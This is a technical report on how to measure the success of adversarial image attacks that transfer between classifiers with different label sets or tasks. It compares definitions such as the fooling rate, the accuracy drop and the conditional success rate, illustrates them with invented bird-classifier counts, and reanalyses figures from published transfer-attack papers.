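# Measuring adversarial attack success when source and target models have different labels or tasks

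## What success can mean when two models share no labels

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly so that a computer-vision model gives a wrong answer, while a person still sees what was there before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that images built to mislead one neural network often mislead another with a different design or different training data, an effect called transfer. Transfer matters for security because attackers rarely have a copy of the system they are attacking. They can build the images on a model of their own, called the source model (also the surrogate or white-box model), and submit them to the target model without using its internals.

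Evaluators limit how much an attacker may change an image, since unlimited changes would make success trivial. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 10 is common. Some papers measure the change differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, reported the root mean square change over all pixels, which was about 23 for the images they built on a single network. A root mean square cannot exceed the largest single change, so an image within a budget of 10 could not reach 23. Success rates from the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

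The running example is an experiment from *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The source model classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. One of the target models classifies birds from CUB-200-2011, which has 200 species and 5,740 test photographs. The attacker trains an image-altering network against the source model, using only ImageNet pictures. That network then changes each pixel value in a bird photograph by at most 10, and the bird classifier receives the result. The attacker has never seen the bird classifier's training data and may not query the classifier.

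### Why the usual question breaks down

When both models come from the same benchmark, evaluators measure how many of the images that fool the source also fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts a model as fooled when its top answer differs from the true label. If P images fool the source and Q of those also fool the target, the rate is Q/P. The survey calls this ratio the fooling rate, but other papers use that name for the share of all test images whose predicted label changes. From here on, this report uses the second meaning.

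*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) contrasts the conditional probability with a joint probability, the chance that both models fail. The joint probability is a poor basis for comparing settings because it depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack worked on the source.

Both versions need a true label that appears in both models' label lists. If a photograph shows a bird species that ImageNet lacks, the source's answer is wrong both before and after the attack. Read literally, the condition "the source's answer differs from y" holds for every such photograph, so P is the whole test set and Q/P is the target's error rate, regardless of how the source answers. On a stricter reading, in which the source must have been right at first, P is zero and Q/P is undefined.

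An evaluator could count the source as fooled whenever its answer changes. This is computable, since an ImageNet classifier returns one of its 1,000 classes for any picture. But a change from one wrong class to another is not very informative, and attacks in this setting often do not aim for it. Zhang and colleagues trained their network, without using labels, to make the source's internal features for the altered picture as different as possible from those for the clean picture. In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual training loss, cross-entropy, because it requires the correct answer, which their attacker cannot know. They used entropy instead, which can be computed from the model's output alone and rises as that output spreads more evenly over the classes.

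Both groups define success using only the target model's outputs. If f is the target, x the clean picture and x′ the altered one, the attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The bird example only partly fits, however, because ImageNet includes some bird species. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues' *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* lists the junco, the goldfinch and the indigo bunting among ImageNet's classes. The usual question still has an answer for a photograph of an indigo bunting. An evaluator who asked only that question would measure transfer on those few species but report it as transfer to birds in general.

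### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

An attacker can try to make the model give any wrong answer, which is an untargeted attack, or a specific answer chosen in advance, which is a targeted attack. An example of a targeted attack is making the bird classifier label a sparrow as an albatross.

Untargeted success can mean that the attack changed the classifier's answer or that it made the answer wrong, and these two measures can disagree on the same picture. Suppose the bird classifier labels a clean photograph of a herring gull as a California gull, and labels it as a ring-billed gull after the attack. The attack succeeds by the first measure because the answer changed, but the number of wrong answers stays the same because the original answer was already wrong. If the attack instead changes the answer to "herring gull", it still counts as a success by the first measure, even though accuracy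 improves. Zhang and colleagues use both measures in one paper, stating their aim as a changed answer and then reporting accuracy.

Targeted success is much harder to achieve than untargeted success, even when the label lists match. Liu and colleagues chose 100 images that five ImageNet networks all classified correctly, built adversarial versions on one network at a time by direct optimisation, and tested them on the other four. Those four labelled 5% to 39% of the images correctly in the untargeted test, depending on the pair, but gave the chosen class for at most 4% in the targeted test. When Liu and colleagues built the targeted images on four networks at once, the fifth gave the chosen class for 11% to 46%. A claim of "successful transfer" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the success was targeted or untargeted.

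### Four situations

Recent surveys sort transfer by what changes between the models. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-model, cross-dataset and cross-task transfer, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) also separates cross-model from cross-dataset. "Cross-dataset" is too broad for measurement because it covers both two digit classifiers that share all ten answers and the ImageNet source with the bird target. It is more useful to distinguish cases by how much the two models' label spaces, the sets of answers they can give, overlap.

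| Situation | "Fooled the source" | Untargeted success on the target | Targeted success on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels, other training data | Defined for every image | Wrong or changed answer | Defined; the attacker can aim at the class through the source |
| Partly shared labels | Defined only for images whose true class is on both lists | Wrong or changed answer | Defined; the attacker can aim directly only at shared classes |
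| Disjoint labels | Undefined | Wrong or changed answer | Defined; the attacker needs a stand-in class on the source |
| Different tasks | Defined, if at all, only for the source's own task | Worse or changed output, by the target task's own score | Defined once the evaluator has specified the chosen output |

Two models can have the same labels but different training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two disjoint halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial digits built on one network had an error rate of 5.9% on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the distortion by roughly 60%, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that strength gave only 2.7%. Every notion of success applies here because the models share labels, and researchers can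 also test whether both models make the same mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that models which misclassify an adversarial example often agree on the wrong class. Researchers can check this agreement directly only if both models have that class as a label.

**Partly shared labels.** ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of 365 scene categories, have about ten classes in common, according to Inkawhich and colleagues. An average over all 365 categories would mostly measure success on classes that only the target has. If the two models shared most of their classes, the same average would mostly measure ordinary transfer. Evaluators should compute success separately for shared classes and target-only classes, since the attacker's knowledge differs between them.

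When the source and target models share no labels, untargeted success can still be measured on the target, because each of the target's own test images still has a correct label. Targeted success can be measured too, because the chosen class has to exist only on the target's list. But the attacker can't use the source to check that an image is now classified as an albatross, for example, if the source has no albatross class. Inkawhich and colleagues work around this by using a related class from the source's list.

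A segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel, while a depth-estimation model outputs distances and has no categories. If one altered pixel counted as a changed answer, almost any disturbance would succeed. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, noted that fooling has a clear definition for recognition but not for other tasks, and defined it using the score each task already uses, which makes success a matter of degree. Guo and colleagues similarly extend targeted attacks to other tasks, where an attacker might want a detector to report a particular object or a segmentation model to draw a particular false outline.

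### How the question arose

Early experiments stayed within one benchmark, so the source and target models shared labels. In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested their ImageNet attacks on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service with a different label set. They submitted 400 adversarial images and judged the returned labels by eye. Of the targeted images built on a single network, 57% received labels irrelevant to the true content and 2% received labels close to the chosen class. For images built on several networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. In one case the picture showed rose hips, the chosen class was "stupa", and the service returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Most people would accept those labels as close, but Liu and colleagues call the measure subjective, and another judge might judge some labels differently.

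In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) measured success by counting changes in the predicted label instead of using a human judge. Their attack adds one fixed noise pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every picture. They made the pattern without any images, by driving up the activity of the network's convolutional layers. They then tested patterns made on ImageNet networks against networks of the same or nearly the same design trained on Places-205, which has 205 scene categories and 20,500 validation images. The perturbation budget was 10. Counting label changes doesn't require ImageNet's class list, so the same measure works for scenes as well as objects.

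Mopuri and Garg reported the absolute difference between the ImageNet and Places-205 fooling rates, but not the Places-205 rates themselves. They compared this difference with that of an earlier universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) that requires training images. The fooling rate of their own pattern changed less in all three networks, and they concluded that it transfers better across data. But a small change does not imply a high rate. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu later listed ImageNet rates for the UAP. Readers can use these to roughly reconstruct the UAP's Places-205 rates if every difference was a drop and both papers used the same UAP patterns.

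| Network | Fast Feature Fool: ImageNet rate | Difference | Implied Places rate | UAP: ImageNet rate | Difference | Implied Places rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 18.6 | 62.3% | 93.1% | 30.1 | 63.1% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 4.0 | 43.1% | 77.8% | 18.9 | 58.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 6.1 | 50.3% | 78.5% | 24.5 | 54.0% |

On every network in these figures, the older attack's success rate fell more in the move to Places, but it still changed more labels there than the data-free pattern did. The data-free pattern had a smaller effect to begin with and kept a larger share of it. Which attack transfers better depends on whether the evaluator measures the success rate on the target or the drop in that rate from source to target.

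From 2019, researchers dropped the assumption of a shared label list altogether. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues (2019) defined a setting in which the attacker has no access to the target model, its label space or its training data. They attacked ImageNet classifiers using a chest X-ray network. Qin and colleagues later also withheld the image resolution. Inkawhich and colleagues judged that the standard practice of testing among models from one benchmark had probably produced overly optimistic estimates of transfer.

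### The decisions in order

An evaluator with a source model, a target model and a set of altered images has six decisions to make. Their order matters because a baseline is useless until the evaluator knows what it is a baseline for.

1. Choose the success measure. For a classifier this means deciding between wrong and changed answers, and between all test images and only those the target first labelled correctly.
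2. Choose what to compare the number with, such as the target's accuracy on clean images or the effect of random noise within the same budget.
3. Check how separate the two models really are, in their class lists and in the images behind their training.
4. For a targeted attack, settle what counts as a hit and how the attacker may aim at a class that the source lacks.
5. If the target does another task, replace the classification measure with one that fits its output.
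6. Decide what to report, so that a reader can tell which of these choices produced the number.

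## Choosing a success measure for a target that classifies

For each test image, an evaluator compares three labels: the true label, the target's prediction on the clean image, and its prediction on the attacked image. The usual success measures for a classifier all come from this comparison, which has five possible outcomes. The table illustrates each outcome with a photograph of a herring gull and gives invented counts for a test on N = 1,000 bird photographs.

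| Count | Clean answer | Answer after attack | Outcome | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | herring gull | herring gull | right to right | 600 |
| b | herring gull | California gull | right to wrong | 100 |
| c | California gull | herring gull | wrong to right | 40 |
| d | California gull | California gull | wrong to the same wrong label | 140 |
| e | California gull | ring-billed gull | wrong to another wrong label | 120 |

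The target labels a + b clean photographs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 70%. After the attack, it labels a + c correctly, so its accuracy is 64%. The same counts give four different figures for the attack's success.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | (b + c + e)/N | 26% |
| Accuracy drop | (a + b)/N − (a + c)/N = (b − c)/N | 6 points |
| Conditional success rate | b/(a + b) | 14.3% |
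| Error rate after attack | (b + d + e)/N | 36% |

An author could truthfully report either that this attack fooled the classifier on 26% of the photographs or that it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6 points.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) formalizes three definitions of an adversarial example, which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists compactly. Under "prediction change", the target's answer on the altered image differs from its answer on the clean image. The share of test images that meet this definition is the fooling rate. Under "corrupted instance", the target's answer on the altered image differs from the clean image's true label, and the share is the error rate after attack. Under "error region", the answer differs from the altered image's own true label, which evaluators usually don't have.

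*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* also notes that prediction change and error region coincide when the classifier was right on the clean image and a person would still give the altered image the same label. Similarly, if the target makes no mistakes on clean images, the counts c, d and e are zero and all four formulas reduce to b/N, so the measures disagree only because of images that the target got wrong before the attack.

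### The gap between fooling rate and accuracy drop

Subtracting the accuracy drop from the fooling rate gives

(b + c + e)/N − (b − c)/N = (2c + e)/N.

A corrected image counts twice in this gap because it adds one image to the fooling rate and subtracts one from the accuracy drop. An image that moves between two wrong labels counts once because it adds to the fooling rate but doesn't change accuracy. In the example, the gap is (80 + 120)/1,000, or 20 points.

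The number of clean errors is c + d + e. The gap is zero if all of these images keep their wrong labels, and twice the clean error rate, or 60 points here, if the attack corrects them all. An attack on a 200-species classifier is unlikely to get close to that maximum, because most wrong answers that change will become another wrong species. A target with only two classes has no other wrong label, so e is always zero and every changed wrong answer is a correction.

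The gap therefore tends to be widest on targets that were inaccurate before the attack. The next table shows one attack on three hypothetical targets, each tested on 1,000 images. On every target, the attack makes one in seven correct answers wrong. It also corrects 13.3% of the wrong answers and changes another 40% of them to a different wrong label.

| Clean accuracy | b | c | e | Fooling rate | Accuracy drop | Conditional success rate |
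|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 136 | 7 | 20 | 16.3% | 12.9 points | 14.3% |
| 70% | 100 | 40 | 120 | 26.0% | 6.0 points | 14.3% |
| 40% | 57 | 80 | 240 | 37.7% | −2.3 points | 14.3% |

As clean accuracy falls, the fooling rate more than doubles, while the accuracy drop shrinks and then becomes a small gain. The 40% classifier therefore ranks as the most vulnerable target by fooling rate but the safest by accuracy drop. Real targets would not share the three tendencies so exactly, but differences in clean accuracy alone are enough to reverse the ranking.

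The fooling rate is in fact a weighted average. Write A for clean accuracy, W for the clean error rate (1 − A), C for the conditional success rate, and s for the share of initially wrong images whose label changes. Then

fooling rate = A × C + W × s.

In the bird example, s is 160/300, or 53.3%, so the fooling rate is 0.7 × 14.3% + 0.3 × 53.3% = 26%. The fooling rate exceeds C by W × (s − C), so the two cannot differ by more than the clean error rate. For most classifiers, s is probably above C, because an image that a classifier gets wrong often lies close to a boundary between classes, where a small disturbance is enough to change the label.

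### Recovering the counts from published figures

If a paper reports only clean accuracy, accuracy after attack and the fooling rate, a reader can still narrow down the counts. Clean accuracy minus accuracy after attack is the accuracy drop D, and the fooling rate minus D is the gap G = (2c + e)/N. Since e cannot be negative, c/N is at most G/2. Since c + e cannot exceed the number of clean errors, c/N is at least G − W, where W is the clean error rate, or zero if G − W is negative. The share of images that went from right to wrong is D + c/N.

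For the bird example, these limits put c between 0 and 100 photographs and b between 60 and 160. The conditional success rate must therefore lie between 8.6% and 22.9%. The true value is 14.3%. The range is wide, but it excludes the 26% that a reader might wrongly take from the fooling rate.

Some papers report the fooling rate and the accuracy after attack without the clean accuracy. Those two figures add up to 1 + (c − d)/N, where N is the number of images, c is the number that go from a wrong label to the correct one, and d is the number that keep the same wrong label. A sum below 100% therefore means that d is larger than c. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports both figures for an earlier attack, GAP (Generative Adversarial Perturbations), run directly on the ImageNet network VGG-16 with a budget of 7. The fooling rate is 66.9% and the accuracy after attack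 is 30.0%, which add up to 96.9%, so at least 3.1% of the images had a wrong label before the attack and kept it.

### One name for several measures

The usual reference for the term "fooling rate" is *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the UAP, the older attack in the Places-205 comparison. Its algorithm builds the pattern by working through a set of pictures. For each picture whose label the current pattern does not yet change, it computes the smallest extra disturbance that takes the picture to a class boundary, adds this to the pattern, and projects the result back to within the budget. It stops once the share of changed labels, called the empirical "fooling rate", passes a chosen threshold. The algorithm never uses true labels, so a picture whose wrong label becomes correct counts towards the threshold as much as one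 whose correct label becomes wrong.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports a "fooling ratio", the proportion of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. On 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a perturbation budget of 10, the ratio ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also call these images "misclassified" and write the formula as an error, Err, although it measures how often the predicted label changes. This loose wording matters little at rates as high as theirs, because the share of images that went from right to wrong is at least the fooling rate minus the clean error rate. Even if VGG-F misclassified 40% of the clean images, a fooling rate of 93.7% would mean that the pattern turned at least 53.7% of all images from right to wrong. In the bird example, subtracting the 30% clean error rate from the 26%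 fooling rate gives a negative number, so the fooling rate alone does not prove that the attack made any correct answer wrong. Attacks that transfer to an unrelated target often have fooling rates in this lower range, where the distinction matters most.

Naseer and colleagues kept the original definition and counted every flipped label. They also reported accuracy after attack and, for networks trained on adversarial images, a "% increase in error rate". This is the error rate on attacked images minus the error rate on clean ones, which equals the accuracy drop in percentage points. It isn't comparable with the fooling rates elsewhere in the same paper. Their formal statement of the attack also blurs the distinction by using one symbol, y, for both the true label and the network's answer on the clean image.

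*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for b/(a + b), the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns wrong. It studies classifiers that identify military vehicles in radar images, and simulates an attacker who places metal reflectors on and around the vehicle. It cites the universal-perturbation paper for the name, although that paper uses a different formula.

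The change of definition hardly affects Lemeire and colleagues' own results, because the five classifiers they attacked are between 98.8% and 99.7% accurate. Their main figure, a rate of 69.1% against a network with a 0.4% clean error rate, would move by a few tenths of a point at most under the original definition. On a target with a 30% clean error rate, the change can move the result by more than ten points, as it does in the bird example. Lemeire and colleagues also compute the rate for each class and then average over classes, which gives a different figure from an average over images when classes differ in size.

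The survey by Gu and colleagues gives two further definitions. Its list of terms defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, including those it already misclassified before the attack. Its discussion of evaluation uses the ratio Q/P instead.

| Where the term appears | What "fooling rate" means there | Formula | Bird example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues; Naseer and colleagues | Images whose label changes | (b + c + e)/N | 26% |
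| Lemeire and colleagues | Right answers that turn wrong | b/(a + b) | 14.3% |
| Gu and colleagues, list of terms | Images the target gets wrong | (b + d + e)/N | 36% |
| Gu and colleagues, evaluation | Images fooling the source that also fool the target | Q/P | Depends on the source's answers |

### Rates that depend on fooling the source

When ImageNet lacks the species, Q/P, read literally, is just the target's error rate on the attacked photographs, which is 36% in the bird example. But the target already misclassifies 30% of the clean photographs, so an attack that left every photograph unchanged would score 30%. A reader who takes 36% for an ordinary transfer rate will think the attack is far stronger than it is.

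Accuracy affects transfer counts even when the two models share all their labels. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, point out that an attack can turn a right answer wrong only if the model was right at first. More accurate sources therefore yield more adversarial images, and more of those images transfer to more accurate targets. They tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change to an image that alters its label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 93.3% accuracy yielded 9,085 adversarial images from 10,000 test pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network with 58.8% accuracy yielded 4,995. Most of that difference probably comes from how many pictures each network classified correctly before the attack.

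To remove this effect, Ravikumar and colleagues kept only the images that both models classified correctly. They then divided the number of adversarial images that transferred by the number that fooled the source. This ratio accounts for accuracy but doesn't show how often the attack worked on the source. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks of nearly equal accuracy, each used as the source for attacks on copies of the same design trained from a different random start. The attack was projected gradient descent, which changes the image in many small steps.

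| Source network | Clean accuracy | Images that fooled the source | Images that also fooled the target | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 87.7% | 3,288 | 1,681 | 51.8% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 87.2% | 8,287 | 4,068 | 49.1% |

The plain VGG11 is the slightly better source by the ratio, but the other network is about 2.4 times as effective by the number of images that fooled the target. The ratio matters to an attacker who can build many adversarial images, test them on the source and discard the failures. An attacker who has to alter a fixed set of photographs will care about the number that fool the target.

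Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* by using a different denominator. They also start from images that both models classify correctly, but they divide by all of those images, whether or not the attack fooled the source, so an attack that often fails on its own source scores lower. Both groups still require the source to classify the original image correctly, which is impossible for a photograph of a species missing from ImageNet. When the labels are disjoint, only the requirement that the target classify the original image correctly still applies, and using it alone gives the conditional success rate, b/(a + b).

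Counting the source as fooled whenever its label changes has a different drawback. Suppose the source's label changes on 400 of the 1,000 bird photographs, and the target's label changes on 200 of those 400 and on 60 others. The conditional rate, which counts only the 400, is 50%, although the target's fooling rate is still 26%. The 50% is fair for an attacker who submits only those 400 photographs. For anyone else it overstates the attack's success, because photographs that are easy to disturb on one network may well be easy to disturb on another. A paper that reports a conditional rate should also give the number of photographs it left out.

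Some researchers have concluded that a label mismatch rules out the attack itself. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) wanted to attack a classifier for STL-10, a ten-class photograph set. They wrote that they could not use adversarial images from a 1,000-class ImageNet model because the label spaces differ. Instead, they used a CIFAR-10 model as the source and treated its ten classes as the same as STL-10's, although one class differs (frogs in CIFAR-10, monkeys in STL-10). Their attack does need a correct label on the source, because it works by raising the source model's loss on that label.

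Their success measure has no such requirement. They take the target's accuracy under the transferred attack, subtract its accuracy under a direct attack on the target, and divide the difference by the direct-attack accuracy. A score of zero means the transferred attack does as much damage as the direct one. But the score becomes unstable when the direct attack is very effective. If the transferred attack leaves 50% accuracy, the score is 9 when the direct attack leaves 5% and 49 when it leaves 1%.

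Gu and colleagues describe a related ratio, due to Liang and colleagues (2021), that needs no true labels. It divides how far the transferred perturbation moves the target's output from its clean output by how far a perturbation built on the target itself moves it. An evaluator can compute this for an ImageNet source and a bird target. The calculation requires full access to the target, which an evaluator may have even when the attacker does not.

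### Matching the measure to the question

**Breaking right answers.** The conditional success rate is the natural choice for comparing targets of different accuracy, because it leaves out images that a target got wrong without any attack. But it uses a different set of images for each target. A strong classifier's set includes harder photographs that a weak one gets wrong, and a small change to these may be enough to spoil the answer, so the strong classifier could look more fragile than the weak one. An evaluator with several bird classifiers can restrict the test to photographs that all of them label correctly, much as Liu and colleagues did with five ImageNet networks, but these photographs are easier than the full set.

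**Loss of service.** Someone who runs a bird-identification service may mainly want to know how many more wrong answers its users will get, which is the accuracy drop. This is a net figure, so if the attack spoils 100 answers and corrects another 100, the drop is zero even though at least 200 answers changed. The drop also can't be larger than the target's clean accuracy. Losing 35 points takes a target from 40% to 5%, which is close to total failure, but a target that started at 95% would still get 60% of its answers right.

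*Semantic Structure-Aware Generative Attacks* (2025) proposes reporting the corrections separately, as an "Accidental Correction Rate". A figure of this kind is ambiguous without its denominator, because the 40 corrected photographs in the example are 4% of the total but 13.3% of those the target originally misclassified.

**Instability.** Mopuri and colleagues argue for counting changed answers, because a fooling rate should measure how much a perturbation changes the model's output, whether or not the output was right. A poor classifier that hardly reacts to an attack then gets a low fooling rate, even though its error rate after the attack is high because it was already making many errors. The fooling rate also includes changes that accuracy misses, such as the 120 photographs in the bird example that move from one wrong species to another.

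Another advantage of counting changed predictions is that the test images don't need labels. When Mopuri and colleagues built perturbations for ImageNet networks, they decided when to stop by tracking the fooling rate on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset with a different and much shorter list of categories. An evaluator with unlabelled bird photographs can also measure the fooling rate, but can't compute the accuracy drop or the conditional success rate.

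The objection to the fooling rate is that a changed answer may not harm anyone. If a classifier already mistakes a herring gull for a California gull, a birdwatcher is no worse off when an attack changes the answer to "ring-billed gull". Random noise also changes some labels, so a fooling rate means little without a noise baseline. When true labels are available, the conditional success rate, reported with clean accuracy, is the better main result for a claim that an attack makes a classifier fail. The fooling rate is a useful addition. Without true labels, the author should write "changed" rather than "misclassified".

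All of these rates count every wrong label equally, however far it is from the correct one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) observes that many studies report untargeted transfer without examining which classes the images end up in. This omission matters for a bird classifier, because people also mistake herring gulls for California gulls, but not for hummingbirds. The new labels may also follow a pattern, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found when their perturbations sent most images to a small number of "dominant labels". Such an attack can accidentally correct images that belong to a dominant class but that the target originally misclassified.

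The survey by Gu and colleagues also mentions the Interest Class Rank, which for untargeted attacks is the position of the true class in the target's ranking after the attack. It distinguishes an image whose true species dropped to second place from one where it dropped to 150th. Computing it requires true labels and the target's full ranking, and a rank of 50 means something different among 200 species than among 1,000 classes.

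Every measure that uses the clean image's true label assumes that the label still fits after the attack. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) reports that some attacks produce images outside the dataset's domain, such as blank or noise-like pictures. Other classifiers also misclassify these images, so the transfer rate is high even though the attack has destroyed the picture. A tight perturbation budget makes this unlikely. With a large budget, or one that limits only the average change, the evaluator needs to look at a sample of the attacked images before counting them as successes.

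## Choosing what to compare the number with

A success rate means little unless the evaluator knows the result of the same test without the attack. If every bird photograph is left unchanged, the classifier's fooling rate is zero and its accuracy stays at 70%. Almost any disturbance of the pixels changes some labels, so it is better to compare the fooling rate with a noise baseline, the fooling rate for random noise within the same perturbation budget, than with zero. Accuracy after attack also needs a noise baseline, along with the target's clean accuracy and the accuracy it would reach by guessing.

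### Random noise within the same budget

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues used a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays as the source model. They trained three generators (networks that alter images) against it: one on about 10,000 chest X-rays, one on about 50,000 comics and one on about 80,000 paintings. Each generator altered the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and three ImageNet classifiers labelled the results. Naseer and colleagues ran the same test with Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve). The table gives the fooling rates for noise and two of the generators.

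| Target | Budget | Noise | X-ray generator | X-ray minus noise | Comics generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10 | 23.59% | 40.81% | 17.2 points | 48.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 18.06% | 22.00% | 3.9 points | 33.69% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 17.05% | 20.53% | 3.5 points | 31.81% |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 33.80% | 62.14% | 28.3 points | 67.75% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 25.76% | 34.49% | 8.7 points | 51.78% |
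| DenseNet-121 | 16 | 23.30% | 31.81% | 8.5 points | 50.37% |
| VGG-19 | 32 | 61.07% | 88.12% | 27.1 points | 87.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 47.21% | 62.17% | 15.0 points | 71.91% |
| DenseNet-121 | 32 | 39.90% | 59.49% | 19.6 points | 71.85% |

At a budget of 10, the X-ray generator changes 22.00% of ResNet-50's labels, while noise changes 18.06%. Accuracy is 67.72% after the attack and 70.74% after noise. These differences are small but real, because with 50,000 test images the sampling error of each rate is only about 0.2 points. The effect on VGG-19 is much larger. The attack changes 40.81% of its labels and noise changes 23.59%, and accuracy is 50.11% after the attack and 64.65% after noise.

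Naseer and colleagues' table does not list clean accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues measured 74.6% for an ImageNet ResNet-50. If Naseer and colleagues' ResNet-50 was equally accurate, noise lowered its accuracy by about 4 points and the X-ray attack lowered it by about 7. Noise alone would then cause a drop more than half as large as the attack's.

A reader can also use the noise rates to express the attack's strength as an equivalent noise budget. The X-ray generator's rate on ResNet-50 at a budget of 10 is about halfway between the noise rates at 10 and 16, so the attack is about as strong as noise with a budget of 13. On VGG-19, it is about as strong as noise with a budget of 20. These equivalents are rough because they assume the noise rate rises linearly between the tested budgets.

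A larger budget raises the attack's fooling rate partly because it makes any disturbance, including noise, more effective. When the budget increases from 10 to 32, the X-ray generator's fooling rate on ResNet-50 rises by 40 points, while that of noise rises by 29. On VGG-19, the attack's fooling rate is 26 points higher at 32 than at 16, but its margin over noise is slightly smaller.

This affects how to read the paper's conclusion, which reports success rates of about 88% and 72% on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. These figures match the paper's results for a budget of 32, except that the results list VGG-19 instead of VGG-16. At that budget, noise alone changes 61% of the labels on VGG-19, 47% on ResNet-50 and 40% on DenseNet-121. The 72% also comes from the comics generator. The X-ray generator, whose training pictures and source model are both medical, reaches 62% and 59% on the same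 two networks.

The abstract gives a higher figure, about 99% at a budget of 10, but it comes from an easier test in which the source model is also an ImageNet classifier and only the generator's training pictures come from another domain. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 changes 98.97% of VGG-19's labels. A generator trained on paintings against the X-ray network changes 47.12% at the same budget. Readers of a "cross-domain" result therefore need to know whether the training pictures, the source model or both came from another domain.

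### Making the noise a fair match

Two disturbances with the same budget can differ in overall strength. With a budget of 10, noise spread evenly between −10 and 10 has a root mean square of 5.8, while noise that moves every value by exactly 10, up or down at random, has a root mean square of 10. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the evaluator has to cut it off at the budget, and its strength then depends on the chosen standard deviation. An attack trained to do damage may push many pixels to the limit. If the noise is weaker, part of the attack's lead comes only from the attack's greater strength.

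An evaluator can match the attack's strength by shuffling its perturbation. This means subtracting the clean image from the attacked one, moving the changes to random positions and adding them to the clean image. The shuffled version contains the same changes as the attack, except where values now fall outside the range of 0 to 255, but it has no pattern. If it changes nearly as many labels as the attack does, the attack's pattern contributes little.

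If the shuffled version does much worse, the pattern matters, but it may not depend on the source model. Stripes or circles drawn by hand might work just as well. To test the source model's contribution, an evaluator can train a second generator, with the same design and training pictures, against an untrained network. The difference between the two generators' results shows how much the attack gained from what the source model had learned.

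### Clean accuracy and guessing

*Beyond ImageNet Attack*, the source of the bird example, has no noise baseline but reports the clean accuracy of every target. Zhang and colleagues trained each generator on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs against one of four ImageNet classifiers. They tested the generators on seven other datasets with a budget of 10. Four have broad categories (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house-number digits), and three have fine ones (CUB birds, Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft).

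The accuracy drop is the simplest comparison with clean accuracy. Dividing it by clean accuracy gives the relative drop, which is the net share of correct answers that the target lost. The relative drop is lower than the conditional success rate whenever the attack corrects some wrong answers. For the invented bird counts, the relative drop is 8.6% and the conditional success rate is 14.3%.

The relative drop treats an accuracy of zero as total failure, although a classifier that answers at random still gets some images right. With K classes, uniformly random answers are correct 1/K of the time. If A is clean accuracy and A′ is accuracy after attack, the chance-corrected drop is

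(A − A′)/(A − 1/K).

It is 0 if accuracy does not change and 1 if the attack reduces the target model's accuracy to chance. The next table shows all three measures for Zhang and colleagues' basic attack with VGG-16 as the source.

| Target | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.78% | 57.38% | 36.4 points | 38.8% | 43.4% |
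| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.27% | 22.47% | 51.8 points | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 77.59% | 69.45% | 8.1 points | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| SVHN | 10 | 96.03% | 90.44% | 5.6 points | 5.8% | 6.5% |

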